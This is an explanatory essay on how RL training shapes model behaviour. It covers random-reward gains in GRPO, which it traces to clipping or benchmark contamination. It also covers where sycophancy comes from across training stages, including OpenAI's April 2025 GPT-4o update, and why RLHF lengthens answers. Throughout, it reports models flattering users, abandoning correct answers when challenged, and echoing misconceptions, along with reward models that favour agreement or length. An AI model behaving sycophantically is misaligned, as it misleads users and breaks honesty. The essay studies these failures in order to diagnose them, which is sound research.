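Uninformative scores can still raise accuracy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's final answer to, say, a mathematics problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced the check with a coin toss and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 24.1 points with rewards only for wrong answers.

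The random-reward control suggests that most of the gain didn't depend on the reward's content, at least for this model. Without the control, the researchers would naturally have credited the whole gain to the correct rewards. With Llama 3 and OLMo2, two other families of open models, random rewards mostly left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the base policy's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training on random rewards, about 96% of answers contained code. If accuracy within each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would account for about 10 of the 21 points. The researchers also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15 points without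 any training, by making it begin its answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by nearly 22 points.

Random rewards promoted one habit over another even though they give every answer an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues proposed that the clipping rule, which GRPO shares with PPO, still gives the updates a direction. Once a token's probability has moved far enough, clipping blocks updates that would move it further the same way but not updates that would move it back.

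Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through an example with a clipping range of ε = 0.2. For a token with an initial probability of 0.5, clipping starts at 0.6 and 0.4. Random updates cancel between these limits, and beyond either one the remaining updates move the probability back. For a token with an initial probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can matter, and there clipping removes the downward updates and keeps the upward ones. Clipping therefore makes likely tokens likelier and reinforces what the policy already tended to do, which would be a clear optimiser artefact.

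Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the gains by disabling it in three different ways, and none of them gave a robust improvement. However, results without clipping varied greatly between random seeds, and some runs improved by chance, so the test isn't decisive. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

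Wu and colleagues doubt that the model was solving the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It completed none of the problems in a newer benchmark, from May 2025. The obvious explanation is that MATH-500 was in its training data and that random rewards helped it retrieve memorised answers.

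To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved its results steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They conclude that the main cause is contamination rather than the model's general strength in mathematics. Ruling out mathematical strength goes too far, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. They require long decimal answers, so the researchers had to use a reward graded by closeness instead of a simple right-or-wrong check. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these, even if the model had never seen either set.

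Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Clipping could strengthen likely tokens, and those tokens could spell out memorised solutions. The starting measurement is a third factor. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's question, sharply lowered the base policy's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the accuracy it had reached without the template.

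*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative or wrong rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though the model almost never wrote code, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its choices). That paper also rejects contamination as a concern for its own training problems, but the evidence from Wu and colleagues is about test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes models trained with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt can matter even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, treats clipping, contamination and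 model strength as competing explanations and describes the question as open.

All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, rather than human preferences. They show that a change under an uninformative score can be nearly as large as the change a developer wanted to measure, but they don't show that anything similar contributes to sycophancy or long answers in RLHF.

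The same control is easy to build for RLHF. Researchers can randomly shuffle the preference model's scores among the answers to each prompt, which keeps the spread of the scores but breaks their connection to the answers. Giving every answer the same score would not work with GRPO, because all advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Shao and colleagues confirmed this with a version of their coin toss that never gave a reward.

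Subtracting the change in the shuffled run from the change in the real run would still be risky, because an artefact can behave differently when the score carries real information. In the mathematics experiments, random rewards gradually increased the use of code and kept it high. With correct rewards, code use rose quickly, then declined as the model became better at reasoning in ordinary language.

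## Where does sycophancy come from?

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes language models sycophantic. Some have found sycophancy well established before preference optimisation, while others have seen it more than double during that stage. Two groups reached these opposite conclusions about the same model, OLMo 3 7B. They were partly measuring different things. A model can echo a user's politics, overpraise a user's poem, accept a false premise or drop a correct answer when challenged, and a single training stage can make some of these behaviours more common and others rarer.

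### Was the habit there before RLHF?

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and language-processing research. Each question opened with a short biography of the user, which might describe a conservative upbringing, for example. Larger models more often chose the answer that such a user would favour, but the amount of RLHF made little difference. Pretrained models, which had only learned to continue text, were about as sycophantic as models trained with many RLHF steps. On that evidence, RLHF doesn't create sycophancy or remove it.

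In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist asked OpenAI's pretrained models the same kind of question and found no such tendency, reporting the result in a post titled *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*. Neither company had published its training text, so outsiders could not work out why the two sets of models differed.

Some developers now release their training data and a saved copy of the model after each stage, which makes a better test possible. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared these copies for three small models: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They used three tests:

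- The biography questions from 2022. A model that ignored the user would match the user's view 50% of the time.
- SycEval, in which the model first answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, then faces increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is how often it switches to a wrong answer.
- ELEPHANT, which measures whether a model giving personal advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful framing.

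| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
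| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

All three pretrained models matched the user's view on about 72% of the biography questions, which is closer to Anthropic's result than to nostalgebraist's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

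The gains from each stage look more equal in log-odds, the scale on which the effect of optimisation is additive. On the biography questions, Tülu 3 gained 13 points during supervised fine-tuning and 7 during preference training, or 0.77 and 0.72 in log-odds. This conversion is rough because it treats all the questions as alike. OLMo 3's largest gain on these questions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final stage that Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Someone who compared the model only before and after post-training might have attributed the whole increase to preferences.

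A deeper objection to comparing training stages is that a model can pick up sycophancy from the output of earlier models. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the web has filled with chatbot conversations. If RLHF made the early chatbots sycophantic, a newer model trained on their conversations may act the same way as soon as someone prompts it to be an assistant. RLHF on the newer model would then change little, because its sycophancy would already be near the level that scores highest. A comparison of stages would suggest that preference optimisation wasn't responsible, even though it had originally caused the habit in other models. This argument can't explain the 2022 results, since those models predate ChatGPT, but it could apply to all three of the newer ones.

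Models may learn sycophancy from chatbot text in their training data, and this explanation applies more strongly to supervised fine-tuning than to pretraining. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and that those models had already been through preference training. Researchers could test the idea by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with chatbot text and one without, but this would be expensive.

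Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how far each training example points that way. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This comparison suits supervised training, where the model imitates every example, better than DPO, which learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers. In all three model families the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so the preference data did push the models in the sycophantic direction, but the average score of the preference examples is a poor measure of how strongly. The direction may also capture more than sycophancy, since the highest-scoring datasets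 tended to describe named people and use words such as "glad" and "fun".

### Do the labels reward agreement?

If preference training does add to sycophancy, one possible source is the raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to trace sycophancy from the raters' labels through the preference model to the policy. They found that all five of the 2023 assistants they tested were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for instance, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions where a user challenged its correct answer.

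*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined what human preference labels reward, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a logistic regression used these comparisons to predict which answer the rater chose. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

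If agreeing answers beat otherwise equal ones 56% of the time, the score that fits these choices is 0.24 higher for agreement. At η = 3, that difference would raise the rate of agreement from 20% to 34%.

The regression has a weakness that matters for sycophancy. It relies on GPT-4 to judge which answer is more truthful, so if GPT-4 misses errors, some of the reward for being right will look like a reward for agreeing. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, dealt with this by first classifying the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. A language model then graded how far each answer agreed with the claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. (In a separate check, the grader's verdicts on whether an answer was sycophantic matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples.)

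| Dataset | Winner agrees more | Equal | Winner agrees less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Raters slightly favour agreement, often where it is deserved. For valid factual claims, the preference for agreement is about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, where agreement is a fault, it is +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the general claim that people teach models to flatter them. Their Chatbot Arena figure does support a narrower claim, that people want to be told they were right in moral and personal matters.

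Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels favour agreement more when the rater also wrote the prompt, because someone who holds a misconception will prefer answers that share it. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, but their labels favour agreement less overall than those in HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests. The two datasets also contain different questions and answers, so a proper test would need to give the same pairs of answers to both the people who wrote the prompts and people who did not.

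Fitting error could add to this weak preference if most users in the data are right, as in the made-up dataset earlier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise this possibility and recommend reweighting the data so that the preference for agreement is not concentrated in cases that call for correction.

### What happened when Anthropic optimised against Claude 2's preference model?

Sharma and colleagues had access to the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They optimised against it in two ways and tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

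- Feedback sycophancy is the extent to which the assistant praises a text more when the user claims to like it.
- Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy when the user hints at an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is the rate at which the assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

The first method was best-of-N with up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As N rose, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell, so for this policy the preference model favoured truthful answers overall on those two tests. Selecting answers with this model still left more sycophancy than selecting them with what Sharma and colleagues called the "non-sycophantic" preference model. This was the same preference model, but with an exchange added before each conversation to show the user asking for truthful answers.

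Best-of-N used the same samples and the same N with both scores, so the difference must come from the score. But the extra exchange could also have changed what else the preference model rewarded, and it does not guarantee an unbiased score. The result shows that the same 32 answers included a less sycophantic choice, and that the original preference model scored another answer higher.

The second method was Claude 2's reinforcement learning, during which feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. Mimicry had fallen under best-of-N with the same preference model, so its scores alone can't explain the rise. The two tests used different starting policies, and the reinforcement learning also used its own mixture of prompts. Either difference could have reversed the trend, as could an artefact of the optimiser. Sharma and colleagues left the interaction between preference model and optimisation algorithm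 to future work.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and infers that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. It adds that training against a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it. This is a fair inference about the preference model's scores, but reinforcement learning can only promote corrections that the policy sometimes produces.

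The last experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used 266 common misconceptions. Prompted to support each one, the helpful-only model wrote 4,096 persuasive answers, and its own preference model selected the best. Claude 2's preference model chose these sycophantic answers over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more labels from such raters would therefore not fully solve the problem.

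Sharma and colleagues then ran best-of-N on the model they had prompted to be sycophantic. With N = 4,096, about 75% of the answers selected for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. An oracle that always picked a truthful answer when one was available would have lowered this to about 25%. We can attribute that 25% to the policy, since the oracle fails only when none of the samples corrects the user. The other 50 percentage points come from the preference model, which chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. These shares hold only for this deliberately sycophantic policy at this N. With a smaller N, the oracle would more often have no truthful answer to pick, so the policy's share would be larger.

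### Does the score gap predict the direction of change?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls, as their theory implies for weak optimisation. They used questions from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored the answers with three public preference models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

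The reward gap was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the preference models scored corrections higher most of the time. Challenges to an earlier answer produced slightly more positive gaps than suggestions did, and the figures were similar across the three models despite their different sizes. Whether optimisation raises sycophancy overall depends on the mixture of prompts and the size of the gaps.

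Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a policy that had not written any of the test answers. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts with positive gaps and fell on the rest. The gap depends on the answers as well as on the preference model, so its sign might not have carried over to the new policy's answers, but these results show that it did.

The measured gaps may reflect more than agreement. To get agreeing answers, Shapira and colleagues told the model to support the user's stance and never acknowledge that it could be wrong. To get corrections, they told it to put accuracy first. These instructions probably changed tone and confidence too, and the researchers warn that they did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts also don't involve a false claim. In one of three examples drawn at random to illustrate the scores,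 the user asks, "What is your favorite color?" and guesses blue. If a confident tone accounts for part of the gap, the best-of-N result would still follow, because best-of-N selects for whatever the score rewards. The sign test therefore supports the claim that the score determines the direction of the change, but it doesn't show which feature of agreeing answers the score rewards.

They also compared a supervised model with a public version of it trained further with PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts. This comparison is weaker because they did not train the PPO model themselves and do not report the reward gaps of the preference model its developers used. Without those gaps, we can't tell whether PPO increased sycophancy in line with the preference model's scores or against them.

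Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how changing the score used in training affects sycophancy. From values that people generally like in an assistant, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, they selected 20 that made an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, once with the judge told to emphasise a value and once with it told to suppress that value. After 1,000 steps, the emphasised versions led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed versions. Both runs used the same optimiser, so its side effects should largely cancel. The effect is small even though the researchers chose values that tended to cause it, and values drawn at random raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

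### How can neutral-looking data produce sycophancy?

In all these cases, a person or a model preferred agreement. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp rise in sycophancy where the labels, if anything, penalised it.

The study used OLMo 3 7B, whose developers trained it with DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. For nearly half of the pairs, nobody judged the answers. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the winning answer, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the losing answer. This method, called delta learning, is based on the theory that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two other models' answers. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models.

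To measure sycophancy, Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways that named no alternative, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model dropped its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The following table also gives results for six challenges that named a wrong option, and general accuracy on MMLU, the source of the questions.

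| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Gives in to a bare challenge | Gives in when the user names a wrong option | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% | 56.3% |
| DPO, all pairs | 31.6% | 96.7% | 57.5% |
| DPO, GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% | 57.2% |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% | 98.7% | 57.7% |
| DPO, the same two models reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% | 39.3% |
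| Supervised training on winning answers | 21.3% | 98.2% | 58.0% |

(For the fourth row, the paper's main text gives 35% instead of 38.1%.)

Simple imitation of sycophantic examples can't explain the rise. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 of those, and never in a way that invites the model to abandon a right answer. Blank and colleagues also considered the explanation that Shapira and colleagues favour, in which labels reward agreement and the model learns that "agreement is good". They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, score how far the two answers in every pair agreed with the user. Preferred and rejected answers had almost equal scores on average. When only one answer agreed with the user, it won 10.6% of the time if the user was wrong and 87.3% of the time if the user was right. On their face, these labels reward a model for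 agreeing with users who are right and correcting those who are wrong.

This is strong evidence against rater bias as the source, at least in this dataset. It does not rule out the covariance theory, which concerns the learned score rather than the labels. DPO's implicit score is the log ratio between the trained policy and the base policy, so if the policy has started to give in more often, its score favours giving in by definition. This does not explain how the score came to favour giving in when the labels did not.

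Blank and colleagues' answer starts from what DPO learns when one model, C, writes every winner and another, R, writes every loser. Given two answers A and B, the probability that C wrote A and R wrote B, and not the other way round, is

σ(log[p_C(A) / p_R(A)] − log[p_C(B) / p_R(B)])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score r(y) = log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)]. The best-fitting score therefore rewards whatever C does more often than R, whether or not it improves the answer. Qwen3-32B gives in to a bare challenge 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6% of the time. If the learned score carries over to such challenges, it will be about 3.3 higher for giving in than for standing firm. (That is log(13.6/0.6), or 3.1, minus log(86.4/99.4), or −0.1.)

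The comparisons contain almost no such challenges, so the data don't guarantee that the score will carry over, though it apparently does to some extent. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with other pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

The exceptions suggest that something else also contributes. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet making its answers the winners nearly doubled the student's rate, to 24.5%. Perhaps the student learned more generally to respond like a stronger model. Six of the 11 challenges are instructions, for example to correct itself or admit the mistake, and stronger models may be better at following instructions. In a pair from the OLMo 2 family, however, the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. Making its answers the winners raised the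 student's rate to 17.9%, while making them the losers left the rate at 11.9%. So the teachers' sycophancy seems to matter even when the more sycophantic teacher is the smaller one.

### The data, the objective or both?

Keeping the objective but reversing the winner and loser in the data cut the rate from 38% to 0.6%. The 0.6% figure exaggerates the benefit, because learning to write like Qwen3-0.6B badly damaged the model. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 39%, and it still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong option.

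The results for Tülu 3 are better evidence, because accuracy barely changed. DPO on the official data lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised it to 27.0%. DPO on the same starting model can therefore reduce sycophancy or more than double it, depending on which models the answers came from.

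The training objective also matters when the data stay the same. Supervised training on OLMo 3's winning answers produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy. Six other contrastive methods, which like DPO learn from both good and bad answers, produced rates between 32% and 45%, at or above DPO's. Two of these figures are hard to interpret because the models often gave no readable answer after the challenge, but the overall pattern fits the explanation above. Supervised training moves a student towards its teacher, whereas a contrastive objective moves it along the difference between two teachers and can carry it past both. The student trained only on pairs from the two Qwen models gave in almost three times as often as the more sycophantic of them.

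The result therefore comes from both the teachers, which set the direction, and the contrastive objective, which allows the student to overshoot. Dividing responsibility between them would be as arbitrary as it was with the reward gap and η. I would still class the result as fitting error rather than an optimiser artefact, because DPO followed its implicit score, and that score treated a side effect of being a large model as a sign of quality. Similarly, the preference model in Hahm and colleagues' experiment learned to reward a keyword because it appeared in better answers.

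This argument has two gaps. Blank and colleagues did not match the supervised and contrastive runs for optimisation strength, so the supervised run may have changed the model less for that reason alone. They also tested only methods that train the policy directly on pairs. Fitting a separate preference model to the same pairs and using it for best-of-N sampling would show whether that model learns to reward the same behaviour.

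Sycophancy would be hard to find by inspecting the data. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 most suspicious pairs, using a method that had previously located the examples behind another unwanted behaviour, but this did not reduce sycophancy. They also found that 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to bring the rate to 31%, which makes the failure less surprising. Because so many pairs contribute to sycophancy, a filter would have to remove most of the dataset. Choosing teachers that are about equally sycophantic, or a varied pool of teachers, looks more practical.

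### Why did two groups disagree about OLMo 3?

Yang and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints with rebuttals and found that DPO raised sycophancy by only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%, while Blank and colleagues found a rise of 19 points. The difference is most likely due to how hard the user pushes. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalate from a simple objection to justifications and citations, and OLMo 3 already gave in to most of them before DPO.

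Blank and colleagues' results show the same ceiling. When the user named a wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. If they had used only those challenges, they would have concluded that preference training had no effect. Among the bare challenges, how often the model gave in after DPO ranged from 0% to 92% depending on the wording, so the average of 32% partly reflects which challenges they chose. The groups agree that Tülu 3's official preference training made the model somewhat less likely to give in.

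Both conclusions about OLMo 3 can therefore be right. Before DPO, the model already deferred to users who supplied an answer. DPO also made it defer to users who only expressed doubt. Developers should look for the source of the first behaviour in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and of the second in the preference data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.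 OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

An added signal can make a model more sycophantic even when the optimiser works correctly. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.4 lower than corrections, while users' ratings score them 1 higher. If the developers add the ratings at half weight, the total gap changes from −0.4 to +0.1. With a base rate of 20% and η = 3, the trained model would agree 25% of the time instead of 7%. This increase comes from the added signal, since η is the same in both cases, but it could be mistaken for an effect of stronger optimisation.

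OpenAI's account is valuable because the company knew what it had changed and could compare the versions. It makes it credible that a biased score caused sycophancy in a system with hundreds of millions of users. It also suggests that a preference signal can restrain sycophancy. The ratings also fit the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions.

However, we can't tell from OpenAI's account how much each change contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish results from training runs that left out one change at a time. It also gave no sycophancy rates and acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not tracked sycophancy. Its trials with users had looked positive, which shows that people liked the new model but not why. Withdrawing the update removed every change at once, so we can't attribute the recovery to the ratings in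 particular.

Memory is a plausible second cause, because it can affect answers without further training. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The models' weights were the same with and without the profile, so neither a preference model nor an optimiser could account for the difference.

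## Why do trained models write longer answers?

Length is the only habit for which researchers have measured bias in both the score and the optimiser. A program can count tokens without a judge, and researchers can hold length fixed, penalise it or reward it alone. Most evidence about the score comes from RLHF on preferences, while most evidence about the optimiser comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

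### How much of the score gain was length?

By 2023, several groups had noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF, and most dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested that view by running PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, and was told, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the losing one.

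They sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the mean score in each bucket before and after PPO. Weighting each bucket b by its share of all the answers, n_b/n, gives the score gain at equal length:

gain at equal length = Σ_b (n_b / n) · (mean score after PPO − mean score before PPO)

The rest of the gain comes from the move to longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
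| Mean length in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total score gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share gained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% share for WebGPT is unreliable, because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it. With three times the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. Stack's high share may be partly due to a length cap, since its answers were already close to the limit before training.

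This analysis can't show why the answers grew longer. If a fault in PPO had lengthened them, a preference model biased towards length would still have scored them higher, and the table would look much the same.

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the preference model with a score that depended only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a target length L. Simulated annotators compared each trained policy's answers with the base policy's. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained with the preference model. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

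PPO on the length score alone seems to have changed something besides length. The length-only policy for WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary PPO policy, whereas picking the longest of eight base-policy answers gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. The length-only results therefore don't show that the learned score taught the policy nothing except length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led the policy to produce more descriptive text, since removing it produced longer answers that won less often on WebGPT and RLCD. A run with random scores, like those in the mathematics experiments, would show whether PPO in this set-up raises the win rate whatever the score.

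### Changing one stage at a time

The more direct evidence comes from changing the data, the preference model's training or PPO separately.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| PPO: KL penalty tripled | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| PPO: scores rescaled | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| PPO: long answers left out | 127 | – | – |
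| PPO: length penalty added to the score | – | – | 72 |
| Data: pairs balanced by length | – | 148 | 82 |
| Data: answers to other prompts added as losers | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Preference model: trained only on pairs it found hard | 141 | 244 | 97 |

(The numbers are mean lengths in tokens. In the PPO rows, a dash means that training failed to raise the score.)

None of the changes to PPO brought answers back to their original length. Several made them much shorter, but those runs also reached lower scores, so they may simply have optimised less.

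Balancing the Stack data had a much larger effect. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, at every size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.55 to −0.09. After PPO, answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the base policy, and the simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. On this dataset, the same optimiser lengthened or shortened answers depending on the comparisons used to train the reward model.

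Length bias was much stronger in the preference model's scores than in the labels. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, but the scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the preference model was unsure about most of them. Where it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when that answer had lost. This looks like fitting error, with the preference model learning the easy pattern and little else. In RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing, so other features of the longer answers must have kept it high.

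These were small models trained on noisy data, and preference models have since become more accurate. But the newer ones that Bharadwaj and colleagues audited in 2025 also overvalued length.

### Taking length out of the signal

If the preference model's score causes answers to grow longer, removing length from the score should reduce that growth without any change to the optimiser. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. They trained the sum of the two to predict the human labels, with extra loss terms that pushed the length output to correlate with token count and the quality output not to. They then discarded the length output and optimised the policy against quality alone.

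The correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03, and accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. With both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm that has no value function, GPT-4 rated the new policies' answers above ordinary policies' answers of similar length, except among the shortest. Eight students also preferred the new policies' answers at matched lengths. The improvement under two different algorithms suggests that the ordinary score is a source of the problem. The optimiser's settings also contributed, since with the score unchanged, reusing more answers from older versions of the policy made long answers more likely.

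The near-zero correlation overstates how much of the length preference had gone. Longer answers won 66% of the test comparisons, but the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report for pairs with a longer or shorter winner imply that the ordinary preference model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time and the corrected one about 73%. They also calculated the correlation across prompts, which can hide a bias between answers to the same prompt, as Lamparth and colleagues found for another correction. Some of the remaining preference may be justified if longer answers really were better.

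DPO has no separate score to correct, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, changed its objective. They subtracted α times the answer's length from the reward and repeated DPO's derivation, which adds one term inside the sigmoid of DPO's loss:

α(|winner| − |loser|)

Here |winner| and |loser| are lengths in tokens. With α = 0.01, a winner that is 50 tokens longer than the loser starts with an advantage of 0.5, giving it a 62% predicted probability of winning. The policy therefore learns less from that pair and more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

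In the HH-RLHF dialogues, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. Although this difference was only 5%, the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long as either. Adding the length term kept answers much closer to the base policy's length. Park and colleagues measured win rates by having GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Among policies with similar average lengths, the length term improved the win rate by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

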